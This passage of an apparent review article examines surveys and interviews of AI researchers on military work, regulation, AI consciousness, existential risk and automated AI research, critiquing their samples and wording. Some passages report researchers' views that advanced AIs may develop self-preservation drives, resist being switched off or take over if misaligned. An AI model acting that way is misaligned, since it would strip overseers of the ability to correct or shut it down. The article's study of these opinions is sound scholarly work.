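Despite this distrust, respondents' views on military work depended on the application. Each respondent said whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on two of three military applications. Of those asked about each, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% on logistics software. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3 for weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics. The survey also found that 59% supported Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, while 9% thought it was wrong. Thousands of Google employees had protested against the project, which developed computer vision for the US Department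 of Defense.

OpenAI was at that time releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages, citing the danger of malicious use. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked about "pre-publication review", a norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing research before it appears. A majority of 59% agreed that research institutions should practise it, although only 20% agreed strongly. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research or thought it deserved more priority. Pre-publication review is a fairly modest demand, since a discussion need not prevent publication. While 84% thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same about the trained model, which other people could use immediately.

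This survey defined AI safety broadly, and 68% of respondents wanted it to have a higher priority. Few of them could have been specialists, because only 15% of respondents called themselves very familiar with the subject, while 3% had never heard of it.

### Catastrophe and mistaken guesses in 2022

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 480 respondents, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* said researchers "fear" such a catastrophe, which is a stronger claim. Researchers could call the catastrophe plausible whether they put its chance at 1% or 40%. Improve the News also reported that nearly three quarters of the researchers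 thought AI could soon lead to revolutionary change in society, but only 41% thought it should be regulated.

The survey was conducted before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and before the open letters of 2023. More than a third of these researchers could already imagine an AI disaster on the scale of a nuclear war, so those events may have changed opinion in the field, but they did not create the concern.

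This was a "metasurvey" because respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. Their guesses were often badly wrong. They overestimated how many colleagues believed that making models bigger would solve the field's practical problems, and how many thought benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) were useful. They underestimated how many valued linguistic structure and ideas from other disciplines. These mistakes were about research strategy rather than risk, but they are still a reason to be wary of practitioners' claims about what "everyone in the field" thinks. Researchers seem to judge their profession's opinions partly by its most visible members, so an impression that the mood has changed could come from a few prominent people changing their views.

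### Safeguards for AI that might have experiences

A newer ethical question is whether AI systems could have subjective experiences, and what people should do about it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about this in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that such a system already existed, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. Researchers tended to overestimate the probabilities their colleagues would give for these dates, but they guessed accurately when the question asked for a year instead of a probability.

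Of the researchers, 68% thought that developers should already be putting safeguards in place against possible dangers, as did 85% of the public. The statement did not specify the dangers or who might suffer from them, so someone could agree with it out of worry about cruelty to a conscious machine or about a conscious machine hurting people. Of the researchers, 46% thought that conscious machines posed a greater danger to people than other AI systems. The 68% figure is therefore good evidence that researchers favour precautions but weak evidence that they care about AI welfare.

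Support also depended on who would act. Researchers were evenly divided on whether governments should regulate such systems immediately, with 41% for and 40% against, whereas 66% of the public were in favour. But 78% of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should *never* regulate them. Most researchers (66%) opposed an outright ban, and 59% disagreed with the statement that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. Only 17% agreed with it, compared with 41% of the public. Each respondent saw seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so roughly 290 researchers answered each one, and differences of a few points between statements mean little.

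Both groups were more willing to assign duties than rights to an AI with subjective experience. Most researchers thought that such an AI should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly. Only 35% supported "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates, and the right to vote was among the least popular ideas. On average, respondents wanted to be around 60% confident that a system had experiences before giving it any moral consideration.

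### Benefits, responsibility and the greatest worry in 2024

A month later O'Donovan and colleagues began the largest of these surveys, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and produced 4,260 usable responses. They collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language that had appeared on a preprint server since 2020, listed their 165,226 authors and wrote to a random selection of them, offering no payment. The sample therefore included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI, as well as people who build it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. They worked in at least 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), but the questionnaire was only in English.

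O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were about equal to them. Tech Brew (2025) reported the two groups separately, with 54% seeing more benefits than risks and 33% seeing about as much of each. Another 9% thought the risks were greater. Researchers were far more optimistic than the British public. In a 2023 government survey, 28% of the public said the risks outweighed the benefits. Some 36% of the public did not think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

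The researchers and the public agreed much more closely about what could go wrong. From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social contact among the researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared a worldwide sample of researchers with a national sample of the public, but they found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere on any major issue.

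Researchers were not especially protective of the industry. Two thirds agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should be held responsible for their effects in the real world. O'Donovan and colleagues read this as a wish to take responsibility. That is possible, but it is a generous reading, because most of their respondents worked at universities and could have been thinking of companies, while engineers could have been thinking of their employers. A majority also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Only a quarter believed that companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted to require either explicit permission from the creator or a way to opt out, although such restrictions would be less convenient for anyone training a large model.

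The questionnaire also had a blank box where respondents could write the one thing that worried them most about AI. After trying topic-modelling software, which did not work well, O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, including one for answers that did not address the question. The table shows a selection.

| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
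| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

An answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%, and the 3.4% for existential risk includes people who also mentioned something else. But adding "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" to existential risk would give up to 8.4%, close to the share for misinformation.

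In nearly a quarter of the answers, respondents blamed how people use AI, whether maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking. They blamed the technology itself or the people behind it less often. About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable and 24% did not. Those who thought it was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

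These opinions are more than two years old. Tech Brew pointed out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

### High risks and high benefits in 2025

A question about the balance of risks and benefits has a weakness that is easy to miss. Someone who expects AI to bring huge benefits and huge dangers would answer "about equal", but so would someone who thinks it will make little difference either way. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard avoided this by having 2,352 AI scientists rate risks and benefits separately. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise their 2025 results as follows:

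| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and it was twice the size of the group that was simply positive. This suggests that many of the people who called the two "about equal" in the UCL survey were not neutral, though different people answered the two surveys. Optimism and worry should therefore not be treated as opposite ends of one scale, since researchers can become more excited about AI and more alarmed by it in the same year. Bao and colleagues found their scientists through a database of journal articles and wrote only to the corresponding authors. About 8% replied, so nonresponse may have biased these results too.

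AAAI, whose 2009 panel had been so unworried, published a smaller survey in 2025 with 475 respondents. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% said they would give priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The choice was slightly tilted toward caution, because hardly anyone would say they preferred an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. The options also overlapped, since a researcher at a company building AGI could sincerely claim to be pursuing both. Respondents may also have seen little point in pursuing AGI directly, because 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce it. They might be less cautious if they changed their minds about what current methods can do.

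In the same year, the Pew Research Center found that the public and a group of 1,013 AI experts both wanted more regulation, even though the experts were much more optimistic about AI. Pew's experts, the preprint authors O'Donovan surveyed and the journal authors Bao surveyed are different populations, but all three were generally favourable to AI and seriously concerned about its effects.

### Catastrophe and slowing down in 2026

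Two more recent results sound much more alarming, and both need careful interpretation. The first is from a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 international experts on 24 risks. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at more than 10%. The most important risks included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power, and false information. For several risks, the experts still put the probability at 10% or more even assuming practical countermeasures were in place.

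The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower here than in the questions about extinction. It covered more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and single hurricanes have cost that much. A researcher could expect cyberattacks to do that much damage by 2030 and still think human extinction very unlikely. The panel's opinions on responsibility were closer to those in the earlier surveys. It assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of frontier AI and to those who govern them, and it saw users and the general public as the groups exposed to harm.

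On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. He took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. It is unclear who organised the survey, how many researchers took part, and how the organisers found them and worded the question.

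Those details could change the meaning of the result considerably, so for now it is a reason to look for better evidence. "Slowing or stopping" combines two opinions, and the majority could consist almost entirely of people who want a modest slowdown or mostly of people who want a complete halt. Only a few companies build frontier models, so most academics could support slowing them down without expecting any effect on their own research. A majority would be unsurprising if the sample came from a mailing list of people interested in AI safety, but it would be a major finding about the profession if the sample was randomly drawn from conference authors.

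### How 3% and 5% can both be right

People have often cited the UCL survey's 3% and the AI Impacts median of 5% on opposite sides of an argument. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by a member of the UCL team, answers "Our survey suggests not". Scientific American reported that critics of effective altruism already thought its preoccupation with speculative dangers was distracting society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The 3% appears to support their view.

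But the two numbers measure different things. If 100 researchers all put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, a survey that asks them for that probability will have a median of 5%. Another survey might ask the same researchers for the one thing that worries them most. If three name extinction and the other 97 name criminals, fake news, lost jobs, biased algorithms and so on, the result for extinction is 3%, even though the researchers' views are the same in both surveys.

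The two results could also change independently. All 100 researchers could double their estimate to 10% while the same three remained the only ones to rank extinction first. Or a frightening news story could lead 30 of them to rank it first without changing anyone's 5% estimate. So neither result can be worked out from the other, and a change in one is not evidence of a change in the other.

A low share of first choices in the UCL survey does not imply a lack of concern. With one blank box and 51 categories of answers, almost every worry gets a small share. Only 4.5% of researchers named bias as their greatest worry and 4.0% named privacy, so the reasoning in the article's title would imply that researchers were not concerned about those either. Yet Zhang and colleagues' respondents had put bias in criminal justice and data privacy among the most important problems for governments and companies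 to manage.

The answers from those 97 researchers still seem odd. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked the dangers of AI by multiplying probability by harm would put extinction first, far above fraud or fake news. Perhaps most people don't worry that way, and give more weight to harm they can already see or do something about. Or perhaps the researchers don't fully believe their own 5%, and would give a much lower number if they had to act on it. Only the second explanation would undermine the probability estimates. Nobody has settled which is right, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask the same researchers both questions and have them explain their answers.

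A probability question can show whether researchers dismiss a danger, or whether their estimates have risen since the last survey. An open question is better for finding out what is on their minds, and it can turn up worries, such as hype, that the questionnaire's designers may not have thought of. Responsible AI UK supports this use of open questions, describing the answers as a guide to how researchers see risks at present, not as predictions. Neither kind of question shows whether researchers support a particular law. For that, a survey has to describe the law and who would enforce it, because Dreksler and colleagues' respondents were much keener on safeguards by developers than on immediate regulation by governments.

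### Why these surveys do not form a trend

The questions about regulation and the speed of development seem the most suitable for looking for a trend over time, since all of them let researchers choose a more cautious option. The 2023 figure, from the AI Impacts survey, counts everyone who preferred slower progress.

| Date | Cautious answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Improve the News | AI should be regulated | 41% |
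| 2023, AI Impacts | AI progress should be slower than at present | 35% |
| May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues | Governments should now regulate AI that has subjective experience | 41% |
| November 2026, Sandle | Frontier AI development should slow down or stop | Over 50% |

Researchers may have become more cautious since 2024, but the table can't show this because it combines questions about regulation with questions about speed. A person can want strict regulation of AI and rapid progress at the same time, so the apparent rise in the share wanting caution, from about 40% until 2024 to more than half now, may reflect the different questions. The wording matters just as much among the questions about speed. In 2023, 27% of respondents preferred AI to continue at its current rate and were not counted in the cautious share of 35%. Many of them would presumably have disagreed with a statement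 in the UCL survey that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". If all of them had, the cautious share for 2023 would have been 62%. That difference comes entirely from the choice of question and is larger than the apparent rise between 2024 and 2026.

The samples also differ, which can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The gap is much more likely to exist because people who go to a public event about existential risk are already worried about it than because fear of AI rose tenfold in a little over two years. The changed wording and the rapid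 progress of AI between the two surveys may also have contributed.

The surveys of researchers differ in the same way, though less dramatically. Zhang and colleagues wrote to authors at two elite machine learning conferences, Michael and colleagues to researchers in natural language processing, and O'Donovan and colleagues to anyone who had posted a preprint in one of four broad fields. To measure a real trend in these opinions, one of the teams would have to ask the same questions, word for word, of a new sample found in the same way. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues would be a good one to repeat, because the full questionnaire is published and a list of recent preprint authors is easy to compile.

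## Differences between companies, universities, job roles and countries

Researchers at universities and in companies apparently hold similar views on the chance of extinction. AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5% among both academics and people in industry. Most respondents to the surveys of researchers worked at universities, so the surveys would be a poor guide to opinion in companies if company researchers thought very differently. Opinions differ more on whether companies deserve trust. They also differ more between men and women, and between safety researchers and everyone else.

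### Companies and universities

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the greatest worries about AI among researchers in companies and universities. Company researchers more often named hype (7% versus 4%) and job losses (9% versus 7%), while 2% of university researchers and almost no company researchers named the environment. About 3% in each sector named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK.

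The gaps on hype and the environment are too large to be due to chance. O'Donovan and colleagues give the same p-value, 0.00002, for both, which may be a slip, but both gaps remain significant when recalculated from the rounded percentages. The gap on jobs is less certain. At most about 850 of the 3,718 answers came from outside universities, so a two-point gap has a margin of error of about two points. The team also had 51 categories to compare, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three false differences even if the sectors held the same views. So few people named existential risk that the test could miss a real difference, even if researchers in firms were 40% more likely to name it (4.4% against 3.1%, say).

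Industry researchers worried more about hype than academics did, perhaps because they have to deliver what marketing departments promise. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar shares in both sectors thought that most people do not understand those risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The sectors also barely differed on training data, with 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanting companies to train only on material whose creators had given explicit permission.

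The two sectors differ much more on the conduct of the companies. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS to trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and included the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, which the AI Impacts surveys did not cover. About 670 of the respondents worked at universities and 210 at private companies.

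| View | University | Company | Gap in points | Larger than its margin of error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 | Yes |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 | Borderline |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 55% | 63% | 8 | Borderline |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be negative | 17% | 10% | 7 | Yes |
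| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 9 | Yes, narrowly |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% | 5 | No |

The last column treats both groups as random samples, which makes them look more representative than they are. Only 12% of the experts on Pew's list answered, and Pew did not weight their answers because no reliable figures exist on the make-up of the profession.

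The 21-point gap is nearly three times its margin of error, so nonresponse bias would have to be large to produce it. Loyalty to an employer could explain part of the gap, but company staff may also know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. Even so, nearly four in ten company experts had little or no confidence in companies. The two sectors differed much less on AI in general, and majorities in both expected its effect on the country to be positive.

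### Men and women

Pew's experts differed more by gender than by employer. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women, a gap of 27 points with a margin of error of about seven. Men were also more likely to feel more excited than concerned about AI (53% against 30%) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81% against 64%).

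Gender differences almost certainly don't entirely explain the gap in optimism between universities and companies. For a 27-point difference between men and women to produce an 8-point difference between sectors, the share of women would have to be 30 points higher at universities than at companies. Women made up only 21% of all respondents, so the company group would have to include hardly any women.

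Among both experts and the American public, men were nearly twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect. Pew Research Center describes the gender gaps as more pronounced among experts, which is true in percentage points. The gap among the public was only 10 points, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive effect. Experts of both sexes were much more optimistic than the public, so a similar ratio between men and women produces a larger gap in points.

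Female experts were far more concerned than male experts about bias, inaccurate information and the misuse of personal data, but the two groups felt similarly about job loss and about people using AI to impersonate others. In the UCL survey, too, more women than men named bias as their greatest worry (8% against 4%, a difference of more than four standard errors). Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups.

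O'Donovan and colleagues had expected something like this from feminist sociology, which holds that marginalised researchers set different priorities because of their position in society. Pew's results fit that idea well, as 50% of male experts but only 27% of female experts thought that the people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account. More women may also work in the parts of the field that study bias, in which case specialism partly explains the gap. Comparing men and women who attend the same conference would help separate the two explanations.

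However, women in the AI Impacts survey were not more alarmed than men about extinction, since they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

Comparisons by job are rarer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the results of a questionnaire emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers. About 10% replied. The 111 respondents included 73 academics, 18 researchers and engineers in industry, and 10 AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows six of them.

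| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
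| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The groups are even smaller than they look because some people dropped out partway. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so only seven of the ten can have rated the statements. Most of the ten had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship from which Field ran the survey. Even with so few people, the differences between safety researchers and academics on the first four statements are too large to put down to chance. The difference on the last statement could be due to chance, as could all the differences between academics and industry.

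In this sample, therefore, respondents' specialism predicted alarm better than their employer did. But the groups agreed on more than their disputes suggest. Only 17% of all respondents thought that safety work often wastes time, and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% also thought that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have held both of these last two views, which are compatible.

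Field sees two clusters of belief behind the answers. People who expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tend to think that the risks are exaggerated and that people can switch off a misbehaving system. Others expect advanced AIs to develop drives such as self-preservation, and tend to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The respondents' preferred speeds for building AGI split in a similar way. Three quarters of the safety researchers wanted it "eventually, but not soon", while 36% of the industry group wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. The 36% amounts to about five people, so it is weak evidence that people in industry want AGI sooner than academics do.

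### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goals are. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says 21% had "heard of" it.) The less people knew about instrumental convergence, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that AIs can always be turned off. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

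Familiarity is related to respondents' views on risk, but only weakly. Its correlation with calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. For the statement about turning AIs off, the correlation was −0.30, or 9% of the variation. With roughly 80 respondents, the first correlation only just differs from zero. Field overstates the relationship by calling it strong in the conclusion.

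The seven safety researchers may account for most of the correlation. They know the vocabulary of their own field and are also the most worried, so including them creates a correlation even if knowledge makes no difference to anyone else. On the statement about overstated risks, they scored about 1.4 standard deviations below the rest. If they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on familiarity, those two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17 in a sample of this size, leaving little for Field's explanation to account for. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show whether any correlation remains.

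Knowing the jargon is also a poor measure of whether someone has encountered the argument. Although most respondents barely knew the term, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Many were also unfamiliar with specialist terms unrelated to AI risk. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, an established statistical model.

The better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their opinions change. Field did this by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. With about 20 readers per text, the experiment could have detected only a large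 effect, and a short excerpt covers little of the research.

A full public event may change views more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average estimate of existential risk among 89 people at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9% over the evening. However, there was no comparison group, the audience was already very worried, and nobody checked whether the increase lasted. The 25 academics present did not differ significantly from everyone else.

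*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) mentions a project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured debate and converged very little. This suggests that the doubters don't mainly lack information. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about what AI would be able to do and what would follow from it, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology but not about how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are prominent people with settled opinions, so they may be harder to persuade than an engineer who has never considered the question.

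Reading about AI risk probably makes some people more worried, but the effects measured so far are small. It is at least as plausible that people who are already worried seek out the literature or take jobs that require them to know it.

### A survey of safety leaders

The effect of selection is clearest in a February 2026 survey of 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023.

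People who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, and would have had little reason to attend. The 25% figure is therefore good evidence of what this community's leaders think, but it can't be used to estimate views across the profession. It may not even represent safety researchers in general, many of whom work on the reliability of existing systems.

The leaders' estimates of existential risk varied widely. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Some of them thought extinction unlikely and assigned most of the probability to people permanently losing control. Of the 59 leaders, 43 said their community should direct more resources to the risk of people using AI to seize power, while on average the group leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give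 higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation (−0.25) was too weak to be statistically reliable with so few respondents.

### Closeness to the frontier

A category such as "private company" groups someone who builds fraud detection for a bank with someone who trains models at OpenAI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, distinguished frontier AI companies from other companies. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers: seven at frontier AI companies, four who had left one, nine academics, and five at other companies or non-profit organisations.

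Twenty of the 25 identified automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They mostly saw it as making other dangers worse. An AI that speeds up AI research would speed up progress towards every harmful capability at once, and laws, institutions and human understanding might not keep up.

That share can't be generalised to the field as a whole, and Field and colleagues do not claim it can. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on subjects like self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The participants had already thought about automated AI research, and people who think the idea silly were probably less willing to discuss it for an hour.

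Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, so they disagreed mainly about how quickly and easily this could happen.

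The groups are too small for a statistical test to show much. Even if nine of the 11 current and former company researchers had seen a clear path, compared with three of the nine academics, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The way opinions were sorted adds some further doubt, because one author developed the themes alone and the team used Claude, a model made by one of the frontier companies, to classify participants' positions on the main questions.

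The interviews are better at suggesting why the groups might differ. Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI, with encouragement from their leaders. Academics described a culture of scepticism, shaped by decades of broken promises in AI, and one said that anybody who raised such scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher who had left a frontier company thought the views differed because people inside had watched earlier objections turn out to be false as the models improved. Participants also said that researchers who take self-improving AI seriously tend to leave universities for frontier companies, and that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate future progress.

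O'Donovan and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view of closeness. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued in 1998 that the people closest to a technology are likely to be less certain about it than those one step removed. They conclude that their survey supports his argument, which they summarize as "distance lends enchantment".

Their survey is a weak test of whether researchers are less certain about the technology than people one step removed from it. It found a wide range of opinions among researchers, but people can disagree with each other and still each be certain. It also didn't include a group one step removed, such as investors or technology executives, for comparison. Only 5% of the researchers answered "don't know" when asked whether companies should be free to train on public data, compared with 25% of the British public. A copyright question is an odd way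 to measure certainty about a technology, but the result doesn't show unusual doubt among researchers.

The interviews appear to contradict MacKenzie's argument, because the people nearest the frontier were the most confident about how AI would progress, though they were much less sure of the eventual outcome. Participants broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and then at developing AI, but their predictions diverged on what would happen once AI could develop AI on its own. One company researcher compared that point to an event horizon, beyond which it was impossible to see. Frontier researchers may therefore be more certain than academics about the next few years but no more certain about the outcome. Testing this would require a survey that asks both groups for a range of dates and a range of probabilities, and a comparison of how wide the ranges are.

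The academics may also have changed their minds since 2025. Several participants named demonstrations of autonomous research, such as discovering new algorithms, as milestones to watch for, and AI systems have since made such discoveries.

Neither Pew Research Center nor the UCL team reports results for frontier companies separately, and Field's 2025 survey puts all industry staff in one group. At least a thousand frontier company employees asked in 2026 for means to slow AI development, which shows that concern is common at these companies but not what share of their colleagues agree. Results for specialists in AI ethics are not reported separately either. Pew invited people from the ethics conferences but merged their answers with everyone else's. Product managers and designers who neither publish nor speak at conferences do not appear in any of these comparisons.

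### Countries

The evidence on national differences is thin and mixed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, double the median for the whole sample. But in interviews by Field and colleagues, participants who knew Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor in China said that people on the social network Weibo considered it impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared about applications and making money. Other participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, in contrast to Silicon Valley.

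These reports don't necessarily conflict. "First degree from Asia" covers India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries as well as China, and it includes people who have since moved to California. Someone can also fear a catastrophe from AI without expecting an intelligence explosion. The survey result deserves more weight than the remarks about China, because many respondents answered the same question, whereas the remarks come from a few people describing what others think. Field and colleagues call the international comparison speculative.

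Pew Research Center's data can't show differences between countries because all of its experts lived in the United States. Half of them were Asian, but that refers to race and ethnicity.

The UCL data could support a rough comparison with China, since about 300 respondents worked there, enough to estimate a percentage to within about six points. However, the paper by O'Donovan and colleagues only compares British researchers with everyone else. Even a full breakdown would describe an unusual part of the Chinese profession, because the team found respondents through papers in English and surveyed them in English. This excluded engineers at Chinese companies who publish nothing or publish only in Chinese.

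The samples from most of the world are too small to use. Of the UCL respondents, 714 worked in 47 low- and middle-income countries, and 60% of those were in China or India. The other 45 countries averaged about six respondents each.

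## Interviews and observation inside companies and research communities

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have interviewed practitioners, including the product managers, designers and ethics staff whom the surveys largely miss, about how they handle ethical concerns at work. Few researchers observed people at work for long, so the evidence is mostly practitioners' own accounts of who is responsible for preventing harm and what stops them from acting.

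### Researchers in 2016

In the summer of 2016 Sam Work, a master's student at University College London, interviewed 12 machine learning researchers at universities and companies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Work's dissertation, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), is mainly about companies' growing role in the field. Work also asked about ethics, responsibility and how the field governed itself, but left out the answers, noting only that researchers accepted or deferred responsibility in various ways. The researchers' remarks about money and employers are therefore the best remaining guide to their ethical views.

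Researchers in both universities and companies disliked military funding, and one had left a non-profit organisation partly because it took military money. This fits the opposition to weapons research in the 2019 survey, but it is striking in a field that once relied heavily on military money. One estimate cited by Work puts the military share of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974 at 75%. Work suggests that researchers may feel freer to object now that companies offer an alternative. If so, stated attitudes could have changed without any change in private opinion, because a researcher who objected in 1970 would have been turning down most of the available funding.

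The interviewees were fairly relaxed about the companies themselves. Almost none worried that industry was draining universities of talent, and half pointed out that there were too few academic jobs. But one company researcher felt vaguely guilty about "working for the man", and complained that companies were now "dictating the tempo" at conferences. An academic said that reviewers had begun to expect experiments on Atari games, which DeepMind had made fashionable. Another researcher had returned to a university after a company laid off an entire research group that had seemed safe from commercial pressure.

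Most interviewees also expected the boom to end, as earlier AI booms had. This may have affected how they thought about risk, since people who expect a technology to disappoint have less reason to fear what it would do if it succeeded.

### Product teams and the first ethics staff

Researchers soon began to study the people who put machine learning into products. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said that their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it in their own time. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none.

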